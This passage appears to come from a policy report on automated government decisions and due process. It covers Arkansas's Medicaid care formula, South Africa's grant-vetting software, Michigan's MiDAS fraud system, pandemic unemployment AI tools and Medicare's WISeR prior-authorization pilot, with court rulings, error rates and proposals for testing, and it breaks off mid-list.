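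The method's designer, Brant Fries of the University of Michigan, told *The Guardian* that it distributes the care a state can afford and does not calculate how many hours a person needs, according to a summary on Slashdot. Fries defends the method but advises states to introduce it gradually and leave room for human adjustment, which Arkansas did not allow its nurses, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*.

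Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, lost about half her care hours in 2016, though her needs had not changed. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Lecher 2018) made her the best-known person affected. Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, lost hours the same year, according to an order by federal judge Marshall. Ledgerwood and six others sued in state court in January 2017.

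The seven said they had lost 43% of their hours on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. For someone on the old maximum of 56 hours a week, that would cut help from eight hours a day to about four and a half. They described harms including going without food, sitting in soiled clothing and a higher risk of falling, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2017).

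These seven were probably worse off than most. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyer who brought the case, writes in *Medicaid Home-Based Care* that about 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts. Some of the others gained hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas complained in a fact sheet, *ARChoices*, that the state had released no data on who had gained and lost.

The lawsuit also revealed that the vendor setting up the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). State officials admitted they did not understand the 16-page algorithm, so they could not have noticed the errors. Dobbs and Ledgerwood each have one of these conditions, though it is unclear how much the errors contributed to their lost hours.

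### What the Arkansas courts decided

Arkansas has its own version of notice-and-comment rulemaking. The state published a notice before it merged the two programmes, but the claimants argued that readers could not have learned from it that a formula would replace the nurses.

On 7 February 2017, Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily barred the department from reassessing the seven claimants and cutting their hours under the formula. The state appealed, but in November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order because the claimants were likely to win and money could not make up for the harm they would suffer in the meantime. Griffen issued his main ruling on 14 May 2018. He found that the notice had not described the nature and significance of the change, and he barred the department from using the formula on anyone in the state until it had adopted the rule properly.

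Griffen therefore ruled only on the notice. He did not decide whether the formula gave people the right hours, whether its mistakes over diabetes and cerebral palsy made it unlawful, or whether the nurses had done any better. The clarity of the notice would have decided this case however good or bad the formula was.

### How the formula came back

The department responded within days by adopting the formula again as an emergency rule, which Arkansas law allows without public notice. A panel of legislators approved it. Griffen suspended the rule, called it "deliberate and calculated disobedience" and held the department in contempt.

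The state then published a permanent rule containing the formula, asked for comments and held five public hearings, as it should have done in 2015. Griffen lifted the ban on 8 October 2018, and the department went back to using the formula, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The following April, the Arkansas Supreme Court overturned the contempt finding by five votes to two. The majority held that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order. This meant the state could remedy its failure to consult the public with a rule made in less than a week and without public consultation. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented because the department had offered no evidence of an emergency. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) explains that the court had dismissed the state's appeal against the main ruling a week earlier because the new rule had made it moot.

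A court did throw the algorithm out, as De Liban and press accounts say, but only for the five months from May to October 2018. The legislature removed it permanently, and De Liban says legislators told the state to get rid of it. They approved a different method in December, and the department started using it in January 2019. The lawsuit may well have helped by attracting publicity and exposing the mistakes, but no judge ruled that the algorithm was too inaccurate to use.

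The replacement also used algorithms. By De Liban's account, it found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost care before they could appeal. He says his side had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. Three disabled people sued, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023). Winning the earlier case about notice had not protected people from a new system with a different legal defect.

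### When judges look at the formula itself

Other American courts have come closer to ruling on accuracy. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho considered a formula that set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. When the claimants' experts examined it, they found that the state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest. The judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and so violated due process. Unlike Arkansas, Idaho could not have fixed this by publishing a better notice. The ruling came four years after the claimants sued, but because the case was a class action, about 4,000 people could benefit without bringing their own cases.

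Houston's schools used a private company's software to score teachers by their pupils' test results, and relied on the scores when deciding whom to dismiss. The company kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the school district could check a score by recalculating it. In 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim, reasoning that a person cannot contest a number that nobody outside the company can check. If a secret method was incompatible with due process, the district would have to stop using it for dismissals, but the judge did not order the company to disclose it. The district settled that autumn and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

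The Houston case settled before a final judgment. It still suggests a useful argument for people facing a contractor's system. They may not need to prove that the system is wrong if they can show that nobody can check whether it is.

### How South Africa vets grant applicants

The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults under 60 who have almost no money. South Africa introduced it in May 2020, during the pandemic. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) takes applications only online and uses software to vet them.

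The applicant declares that she lacks means and answers questions about the money she received last month. The software looks for her name in government databases on tax, unemployment insurance, student aid and population records. It also checks with her bank how much money came into her account that month. If the total exceeds R624, she does not get the grant. SASSA repeats the checks every month.

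Suppose a woman deposits R300 from selling vegetables, and her brother sends R400 for their grandmother's medicine. Her account shows R700, so the system rejects her application. She can appeal online within 90 days, but the regulations bar anything that was not in her application. The application has nowhere to upload a letter from her brother, so the appeal tribunal sees the same R700.

According to Roberts (2026), the organisations that challenged the system told the appeal court that the databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of appeals failed. The high failure rate gives little reason to think the original decisions were sound, because the tribunal could not consider the evidence most likely to change its mind.

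Nobody knows how many eligible people the checks have excluded. A 2021 report by university researchers and a National Treasury team suggested that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, mainly because its employment data were one to two years old. This rough estimate predates the current income limit. In April 2022, when new regulations made the bank check decisive, the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million in a month. The software cannot explain the whole drop, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and the number of applications also nearly halved.

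### Why the High Court rejected the checks

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued in July 2023, with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them on almost every point in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

Section 27 of South Africa's constitution gives people who cannot support themselves a right to social assistance, and requires the state to realise it progressively within its available resources. This let Twala ask whether the checks were a reasonable way to decide who gets the grant. The US Constitution has no equivalent right, and the Arkansas courts never had to consider that question.

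All sides accepted that the databases were out of date. Twala thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep the government's own records accurate. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including money a person was holding for somebody else, and made no allowance for families who share an account. SASSA itself had called the check a blunt instrument. Twala concluded that the government kept using it to reduce the number of recipients and save money, and that the fully automated check violated the rights to equality and social assistance.

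Under the order, income would mean regular money from work, business or investments, and financial support would mean regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. The brother's R400 would count as neither. People would be able to apply at SASSA's offices and use new evidence on appeal. The order also struck down the regulations behind the database and bank checks, along with the income limit and the size of the grant.

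None of this has helped applicants yet. In March 2025 Twala let the government appeal against the whole judgment, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. At the time of the hearing, SASSA was still using the bank checks and the R624 limit, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*.

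The government told the appeal judges that the checks prevent fraud and waste, and that people who are wrongly excluded can appeal. It had conceded in the High Court, however, that the appeal process was too narrow. About 15 million people are on the system, and the government's lawyer predicted "administrative paralysis" if humans had to step in. That concern has some merit. Roughly 6.5 million of those people do not receive the grant, and if an official spent ten minutes a month on each of them, SASSA would need nearly 7,000 full-time staff for that alone. But it could review far fewer cases by letting refused applicants explain a deposit.

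Its figures on cost are harder to assess because the judgment reports the Treasury's warning about a narrower definition of income in two ways, as an increase *of* up to R60 billion a year and as an increase *to* R60 billion. At R370 a month, R60 billion would pay about 13.5 million people. Adding R60 billion to the existing budget would pay about 21 million, more than the 18.3 million whom the government considers eligible. An increase to R60 billion therefore seems more likely.

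The appeal court might reasonably find that the order goes too far. Without both automated checks, the regulations leave SASSA with little besides what applicants report about themselves. The claimants had proposed a milder alternative for the bank check. SASSA would report to the court on how it was correcting specific faults and ignore the check's results until it had done so. That would have protected applicants while still allowing for a better check.

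### How long relief took and whom it reached

| | Arkansas | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| First harm | 2016 | 2020; bank check decisive from April 2022 |
| State or High Court lawsuit | January 2017 | July 2023 |
| Relief for those who sued | February 2017 | None yet |
| Ruling covering everyone | May 2018, lifted in October | January 2025, under appeal |
| People affected | About 4,000 faced cuts | Probably millions |

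For 15 months, the Arkansas order protected seven people while the department kept applying the formula to everyone else. Two neighbours with the same disability could receive different amounts of care because one had found a lawyer. The 2018 ruling then covered the whole state, but it could not make up for the baths and meals people had already missed.

South Africa could repay people, because the harm was a loss of money. A person SASSA wrongly refused every month from April 2022 to November 2026 would have lost just over R20,000. Twala's order does not require SASSA to reopen old refusals, so even if the government loses its appeal, most of that money will probably stay unpaid. American claimants have tried to recover money from agencies and contractors over faulty unemployment systems.

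Litigation can be faster when only one number is in dispute. In June 2022 the civil society group Black Sash challenged South Africa's decision to lower the income limit to R350. The government settled and raised the limit to R624 in August.

### Would technological due process have helped?

Danielle Citron proposed a remedy for such cases in *Technological Due Process* (2008), long before she wrote about Arkansas with Ryan Calo. She argued that automated systems make policy and decide individual cases at the same time, and so bypass the safeguards designed for each. Those safeguards depend on officials being able to explain a decision at a hearing and on the public being able to see a rule before it takes effect.

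For individual decisions, Citron wanted systems to keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each result, so that agencies could give people proper notice. She wanted officials who hear appeals to learn about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on the computer. She also argued that courts applying the *Mathews* test should take account of everyone who benefits when one claimant exposes a fault in the software. For the system as a whole, she wanted agencies to publish the source code, test it thoroughly, involve the public and avoid automating decisions that call for discretion.

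These proposals would have helped a good deal in Arkansas. Testing the software on invented patients with common conditions would probably have revealed the problems in how it handled diabetes and cerebral palsy before anyone lost care. An audit trail could have shown a person with cerebral palsy that the software had not counted her diagnosis properly. Publication would have let Legal Aid look for mistakes without suing first. But public consultation has limits, since the department held hearings in 2018 and then kept the formula.

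In South Africa the regulations openly provided for bank checks, and the government knew that the checks wrongly excluded people, so secrecy was not the main problem. An audit trail would show the vegetable seller that a R700 total had disqualified her, but this would help only if she were allowed to explain the R400. Testing would have measured the errors, but an agency under pressure to save money might not have acted on the result.

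Citron's warning about discretion fits this case best. Somebody has to judge whether a deposit is a wage, a loan or a relative's money passing through, and a monthly total doesn't show which it is. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) similarly argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that automated checks misread informal livelihoods when no person reviews the result. SASSA could still use software to find doubtful cases, then have an official decide them after hearing from the applicant.

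### The case against relying on courts

The 2018 ban in Arkansas hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Between mid-June and October, the department's backlog of home care applications grew from 870 to almost 2,400, and the number of overdue annual assessments grew from 1,360 to more than 2,800. Some applicants presumably needed help to get out of bed, and a flawed formula might have been better for them than no decision.

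De Liban argued that the department could have let nurses set the hours again. But George Failla, an official at the federal Medicaid agency, wrote that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. De Liban replied that the state had asked a slanted question, and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm.

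Nurses' discretion also has problems, since two nurses may give the same person very different hours of care, and someone who gets too few may find it hard to show why. A formula treats identical answers identically, but it can also make the same mistake about everyone with diabetes. Fries's advice to leave room for human adjustment seems better than relying on either alone, particularly if nurses must give reasons for departing from the formula and the state tracks how often they do.

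A procedural rule clearly delayed an automated system here, but this is weak evidence against the rule, because the formula had already run for more than two years with known mistakes before the ban began, and the state could have avoided the backlog by describing the change properly in its original notice. The case is stronger evidence that courts should plan for the period after they stop a system, for example by requiring an interim method for new applicants.

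South Africa's litigation is now delaying a possible replacement for the grant. The social development department says its Basic Income Support policy is ready for Cabinet, but the Treasury has insisted on waiting for the appeal judgment. The delay is partly the government's own doing, because it chose to appeal. Officials still hope for final approval by the end of March 2027, but the Treasury still doubts the country can afford the policy.

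Fixing every SASSA database would not end the shortage of money. The claimants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, told the appeal judges that a government wanting fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. Doing so might leave just as many people without the grant, much as Arkansas was able to bring back the same formula after proper notice. But voters would see that ministers had made the choice, and a woman whose brother sends her R400 would no longer lose her grant because of a bank total.

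## Unemployment insurance in the American states

Unemployment insurance gives temporary benefits to people who lose a job through no fault of their own. Each state decides claims under its own law, while the federal government sets standards and pays most of the administrative costs. Michigan used software that led it to wrongly accuse thousands of unemployed people of fraud, and the state eventually paid $20 million to some of them. By contrast, courts in Arkansas and South Africa told governments to change faulty systems but did not make them compensate the people harmed.

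Michigan let software make accusations that needed a person's judgment. During the pandemic, many states had too few staff to decide claims, and people waited months for money. Several of these states turned to AI to clear the backlog.

### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began deciding fraud cases in October 2013. It applied "logic trees", sets of if-then rules, and a federal judge later called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". That ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* of December 2020, describes the process:

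1. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with benefit claims and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post.
3. If no answer came in time, it recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Some answers had the same result, even from a person who said she had not meant to give false information.
4. It sent notices demanding the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
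5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the state took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

People were accused of intentional fraud, but MiDAS could not distinguish lies from mistakes. The questionnaire did not give the facts behind the suspicion or warn people that ignoring it would count against them. Many had stopped claiming benefits long before it arrived, because MiDAS reviewed cases dating back to 2007, according to Government Technology.

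Kristen Mendyk reported the wrong earnings to Michigan's unemployment agency, but said it was a mistake. She had moved house, and the agency's letters went to her old address. Its software, MiDAS, closed her cases within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency billed her about $32,700 and took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo did not answer a questionnaire posted to her online account, and a year later MiDAS billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

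Some discrepancies could come from the agency's own arithmetic. If it lacked reliable information about when a person had earned her wages, it spread them evenly over time. Suppose a woman earns $3,900 in the first three weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. Spreading her wages over 13 weeks gives $300 a week, so she seems to have worked during the ten weeks when she was claiming benefits.

### How many people it accused

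The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided (a figure from a *Guardian* report in the AI Incident Database) and found that 93% of the accusations, or about 20,900, were wrong. Government Technology reported that the agency was also reviewing about 28,000 findings that had involved some human input, and that these had a lower but still significant error rate.

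Human involvement may have helped less than it should have because staff could use the same logic trees as the computer. An employee who followed the rule that silence meant fraud would make the same mistake.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that MiDAS accused nearly 40,000 people with an error rate of 93%. Accounts of the scandal often combine these figures, but the 93% comes from the cases decided by computer and should not be applied to everyone accused.

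Ho and colleagues estimate that the state seized millions of dollars in wages and tax refunds. By May 2017 the agency had refunded $722,093, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It owed a refund in only 13% of the cases it had reversed, and in many cases it had collected none of the penalty. So for many of the people wrongly accused, the main harm was probably the accusation and a large unpaid debt.

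### Who built it and who objected

Two companies did much of the work. FAST Enterprises signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its commercial software, program the agency's rules into it, prepare letter templates and train staff. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, helped prepare the request for bids, ran the project office and advised on detecting fraud. Agency witnesses testified that the agency controlled the logic trees and that the contractors did not write the questions.

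CSG wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and it suggested giving claimants fewer innocent answers to choose from. But it also recommended explaining the accusation clearly and having an examiner review each decision the software proposed. The agency followed neither recommendation. Even under CSG's proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the software, which would have made agreeing easier.

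People inside the agency also objected. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that his advice "went unheeded", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021). It is unclear whether he told Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became director in April 2014, or her predecessor, or both. In August 2015, when the system had been running for 22 months, Moffet-Massey switched off its automatic fraud decisions after staff told her that it was finding fraud too often.

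The following month, an official at the US Department of Labor told her that an automated system could not make fraud determinations. She replied that her staff had searched the federal manuals and found no such limit. Geskey, despite his earlier objections, drafted a formal letter making the same argument. Their reading had some basis, since a 2012 federal handbook allowed some automated decisions if the facts could "lead to only one conclusion". But an unanswered questionnaire can have several explanations, including a change of address.

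### What the courts made each defendant pay

The broadest correction came from *Zynda v. Arwood*, a federal lawsuit against agency officials. In an early 2017 settlement, the state agreed to suspend collections under the automated system and review the fraud findings, including those of people who had not sued. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

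Until then, switching off the software had not cancelled its results. In January 2017, 17 months after the shutdown, the agency was still asking a bankruptcy court not to release Cahoo from her debt. It reconsidered her case about a month later.

Grant Bauserman sued Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, which had billed him $19,910 in December 2014. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund in June 2015. It cleared him that September and returned the money. Bauserman sought compensation for the violation of his right to due process. The state argued that he had sued too late and that its constitution did not entitle him to damages.

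It took until 2019 just to settle whether the lawsuit was filed on time. An appeals court had dismissed the case for missing a six-month deadline, but the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six months ran from when the state first took a person's property, not from an earlier notice. Under that rule, one of the three lead claimants had still filed too late.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied in this case. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages, and the third would have rejected the claim under an older test.

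Ho and colleagues say a Michigan court found that the untested system violated due process. The 2022 decision they cite held only that the claimants could recover damages if they proved their allegations. They never had to prove them, because the state agreed to pay $20 million that October. More than 8,000 people shared the money, so the average was under $2,500.

*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, filed in federal court in 2017, tested whether contractors could be liable as well. Federal law lets people sue those who violate the US Constitution while acting with a state's authority. FAST and CSG argued that, as private companies, they were not state actors and could not violate anyone's constitutional rights. Judge David Lawson rejected that defence, having already found that the companies worked "hand-in-hand" with the agency to develop and manage MiDAS. He also thought there was enough evidence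 for a jury to decide whether they had caused the harm.

This ruling helps people harmed by a contractor's system, because a company cannot necessarily escape liability by saying that the agency set the policy. But the court refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone affected, since their circumstances differed too much, and this left four claimants. Ho and colleagues report that the contractors settled for $180,000, less than 0.4% of the system's $47 million price.

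The officials relied on qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated clearly established law. In 2019 the federal appeals court let the due process claims against them continue, but in 2023 it ruled for Moffet-Massey and Geskey, with one judge partly dissenting (Sutton 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*). The remaining claimants had received notices and could have appealed, and the state had taken money from them only months or years later. No earlier case clearly made that unlawful. Qualified immunity therefore favours officials who use a new kind of system, since courts are unlikely to have ruled on a similar one before.

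| Defendant | Result | Time from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| State agency | $20 million settlement | 7 years |
| FAST and CSG | $180,000 settlement | At least 4 years |
| Moffet-Massey and Geskey | Immunity, no damages | 6 years |
| Three other officials | Claims dismissed | 4 years |

Moffet-Massey lost her post. Michigan Public's *State falsely penalizes thousands for unemployment benefits fraud* (2017) reported that the state had reassigned her to "special projects".

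### Why the queues grew

After 2015, state employees had to make Michigan's fraud findings, and a backlog followed. In December 2022 the state had about 800,000 open fraud investigations and had made no payments in nearly 80% of them, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a Mackinac Center news site, which cited the state auditor. Many of these claims were probably fraudulent, because criminals stole much pandemic aid. But any honest claimants among those unpaid had received neither benefits nor a decision they could appeal. A year later, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) said that the state would replace its "antiquated" computer system.

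Ho and colleagues explain why claims take so long to decide. An applicant says why she lost her job, and if her former employer disagrees, an official has to question one or both of them, which can take weeks. The losing side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. These steps protect people from mistakes, but each needs a trained person.

Early in the pandemic, new claims rose to between 11 and 33 times their previous level. Minnesota officials calculated that they would need about 4,000 staff, but they had 1,500. Training usually takes six to eight weeks, and experienced officials have to stop deciding claims to train new staff. After California hired more people, some tasks took two to five times as long. Federal funding for running the programme also depends on the number of claims, so agencies have the least money just before a recession. This funding fell by about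 32% in real terms between 2010 and 2019.

Before the pandemic, about 90% of people received their first payment within three weeks. That share fell to nearly 50% and did not return to 80% until 2023. Early in the pandemic, around 250,000 people waited more than 70 days. The share of decisions that passed a federal audit also dropped, from over 80% to below 60%, so the longer waits did not bring more careful decisions.

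Hearing rights were much the same in 2019, when payments were fast, so they don't explain most of the delays. The number of claims per official had risen since then. But hearing rights make it hard to process more claims without more people, so an appeals office with too few judges has little choice but to let its queue grow.

Civil service rules also limited how far states could automate unemployment insurance. Since 1939, federal law has required states to hire unemployment insurance staff on merit, because politically appointed clerks had been delaying payments. In January 2021 the Labor Department told states that only these staff could advise claimants on eligibility, analyse the facts used to determine it, or make the decision. It also expressly banned automated fraud findings, though the older handbook had accepted some automated decisions. The department expected most states to make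 87% of first payments within two or three weeks, and many could not meet that target without automation that might break the staffing rule.

Federal policy also treated computing as a commercial service that agencies should buy. Ho and colleagues see a contradiction in requiring officials to make the decisions while private companies built the technology. This is better evidence than the federal AI inventories that rules push work towards contractors. However, the outsourcing policy is decades older than the current AI rules, and states had other reasons to hire companies, such as a shortage of programmers.

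### A long wait for a few or a shorter one for everyone

Bauserman appealed on time but waited almost ten months for the agency to clear him. Cahoo waited about 20 months for the agency to reconsider her case. Someone with a valid claim during the pandemic might have waited three or four months. The choice between these failures depends on how many people each one affects.

Suppose 10,000 eligible people apply for benefits. If officials decide every claim correctly but take 13 weeks, the applicants wait a total of 130,000 weeks. If software decides in two weeks but wrongly refuses 6% of them, and each of those 600 people needs a year to win an appeal, the total is 50,000 weeks. The software would cause more waiting than the officials only if it refused more than 22% of eligible people.

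That comparison treats all weeks as equal. The fortieth week without income is probably worse than the second, because by then a person may have lost her home. If the harm grows with the square of the wait, the software becomes the worse option once it refuses just over 6%. The software looks worse still when some people never appeal, since they are never paid. Michigan's claimants also faced a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits, which calculations of waiting time leave out.

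Letting the software approve claims but not refuse them avoids much of this problem. If it approved 70% of the applicants in two weeks and officials took six weeks to decide each remaining claim, applicants would wait a combined 32,000 weeks, and nobody would wait a year.

### Wisconsin's approvals and Nevada's appeals

Wisconsin had a backlog of 770,000 claims despite hiring more than 1,300 people, so it worked with Google on a model trained on past decisions. The model scored each claim on how likely it was that the state should approve it, and could then remove a hold on payment or leave the hold for an official. The state said it denied nobody benefits on the basis of the tool.

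State officials said that the backlog disappeared within a month, and one claimed that the AI "made no mistakes", but state auditors reported a projected weekly error rate of 5.5% to 26.8%. They found that the agency had relied on its initial tests instead of monitoring the model's accuracy. They also told the agency to get written assurance from the Labor Department that the tool complied with the staffing rule. Ho and colleagues estimate that the model removed only about 22.5% of the holds lifted in the six months it ran, so officials may deserve more of the credit.

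Approving too many claims is a safer mistake than refusing too many, but it can still hurt claimants. A state that later notices an overpayment may demand the money back from someone who has already spent it on rent.

The pandemic also led states to buy fraud software, and some of the earlier problems recurred. California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims flagged by a system from Pondera, which is owned by Thomson Reuters. About 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate.

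Nevada has used generative AI to gather information on new claims and recommend a decision. In 2024 it was preparing to extend this to appeals under a $1 million contract with Google. The planned tool would read the hearing transcript and other evidence, compare them with the law and earlier cases, and recommend whether to pay benefits. The state said the tool could cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes.

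Nevada ran dozens of tests on transcripts before agreeing to the contract. It planned to have a referee, the official who decides the appeal, review every recommendation and investigate if she disagreed. A committee would check the system weekly while Google adjusted it and quarterly after launch.

The five minutes seem too short for a thorough review. An hour-long hearing produces roughly 9,000 words, which take most people more than half an hour to read. The plan could still work if the referee who reviews the recommendation also held the hearing, because she would already have heard the witnesses. A former deputy director at the Labor Department worried about officials who are under pressure to clear a backlog and only have to tick a box when they receive a recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation would also take more work than accepting it, as it would have under CSG's plan for Michigan.

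### Testing as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should have to test AI systems and compare them with the people doing the same work. They base this on the *Mathews* test for due process, under which courts consider how likely a procedure is to produce a wrong decision. An agency that has never measured its error rate cannot say how likely that is. They also draw on arbitrary-and-capricious review and procurement law, but accept that none of these imposes an explicit, binding duty to test.

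The amount of testing would depend on the risk. A tool that digitises documents might need only spot checks, while one that decides claims might need a field experiment and continuous monitoring. Agencies could run small pilots without a full evaluation beforehand. Contracts could set aside money for testing, make vendors compete in trials and require refunds if a system performed worse than promised. However, a contract that rewards the wrong result can also do harm.

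Some agencies interpret the rules as requiring an official to make the final decision in each case. Ho and colleagues think this encourages rubber-stamping and does little about faults in a system's design. They would instead have career staff help design and test systems, audit samples of the systems' decisions, and handle difficult cases and appeals.

The agency would very likely have discovered MiDAS's faults if it had run the system on a few hundred old cases and had experienced officials decide the same cases separately. Comparisons with human service can also favour AI. When Ho and colleagues tested Indiana's chatbot, it did well on subtle questions about eligibility but gave completely wrong answers to some factual questions about timing and calculations. However, a 2021 study found that callers to state unemployment offices reached a person less than 40% of the time, and nobody publishes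 how often the answers they got were right.

Governments can do this kind of testing, as the US tax agency, the IRS, has shown. In 1987 Congress's audit office found that the IRS telephone helpline gave wrong or incomplete answers 38% of the time. The IRS began making its own test calls the next year, and by 2008 the error rate was 9%, although callers waited longer. In 1989 it tried software that guided staff through the questions to ask. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the IRS had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund the software without more testing. This demand for evidence did delay a promising system, but the early results were too weak to show that taxpayers lost much from the delay.

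Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that testing only AI favours the existing system, however bad it is. Missouri, for example, had so few staff that people could not complete the interviews they needed for food aid, and a federal judge found in 2024 that the state had broken the law. An agency like this might avoid a helpful tool because it could not afford the evaluation. Testing human decisions as well would be fairer but would cost more, and Congress often requires evaluations without funding them. Judges may also be reluctant to order tests that no statute mentions.

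Ho and colleagues' reading of the 2012 handbook is less convincing. The handbook allows automation when the facts lead to only one conclusion, and they would extend this to decisions in which testing shows that AI gives better results. In their example, officials using an AI fraud tool are wrong 15% of the time and officials without it 25%. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it does not show that the facts of a particular case lead to only one conclusion. A claimant wrongly accused of fraud by an official using the tool still needs to know the accusation and have a chance to answer it.

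Test results also have to reach someone who will act on them. Michigan's director could have acted on her lawyer's warnings, if they reached her, and Wisconsin's agency rejected its auditors' advice to keep testing. A stronger rule would require the agency to publish the error rate and to suspend automatic refusals once that rate passed a set limit, so that claimants would not depend on the judgment of a manager who was using the software to clear a queue.

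## Medicare's AI reviews run by contractors

In January 2026 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began letting six technology companies decide whether it should pay for certain treatments. The companies use their own AI tools, make the decisions themselves and earn money from refusals, whereas Michigan's contractors had set up fraud software for a state agency to use.

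The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, calls this six-year test the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It applies to Original Medicare, in which doctors usually treat patients and then bill the government. Private insurers routinely require prior authorization (approval before treatment), but Original Medicare rarely does, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026).

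WISeR began with 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include epidural steroid injections for pain, neck fusion surgery and nerve stimulators for sleep apnoea, according to Noridian's *WISeR Model*, a page for doctors in two of those states. An internal plan from June 2025 listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible later additions, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, obtained.

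Sixty-six companies applied, and CMS gave each of the six winners one state. Genzeon has New Jersey, Innovaccer has Ohio, Virtix has Washington and Zyter has Arizona. Courthouse News names the other two as Cohere and Humata, which cover Oklahoma and Texas.

### What happens to a request

Suppose a woman in Ohio fractures a vertebra and her doctor wants to operate to strengthen it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), written for the companies, gives the doctor two options:

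1. Ask first. The doctor sends a request to Innovaccer, either directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. The company should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.
2. Treat first. The regional contractor holds the claim while Innovaccer requests the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the company then has three days to decide.

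Before refusing a request on medical grounds, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. The guide does not require this for approvals, so the software can presumably approve a request alone. Companies can also refuse requests for technical errors, and the guide is less clear about whether a clinician has to see those.

A refusal letter must explain the decision in detail, but it does not have to mention AI. The patient gets a copy. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has relevant expertise.

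### The right to appeal

Patients formally have the same appeal rights as before, but they can appeal only after Medicare denies a claim, and a doctor cannot file a claim before providing the treatment. To appeal a refusal, the doctor in Ohio would have to operate knowing that Medicare would deny payment, and then challenge the denial. If she is unwilling to take that risk, her patient cannot appeal.

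This gap comes from moving the decision to before treatment, so it would probably exist even if government employees reviewed the requests. It can make a wrong refusal hard to correct. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court was partly reassured that a disabled person who won later would receive full back pay, but no later ruling can undo a patient's six-month wait for surgery.

### How a refusal earns money

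CMS reimburses its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending that their refusals are supposed to prevent. Medicare already pays some auditors out of the overpayments they recover, but those auditors review claims only after payment.

When a company refuses a request before treatment, CMS works out the payment in four steps:

1. It takes the average amount Medicare recently paid in that state when a patient had the service, leaving out the patient's own share.
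2. It reduces this by the percentage of claims for the service that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, because those savings predate WISeR.
3. It takes 25% of the result.
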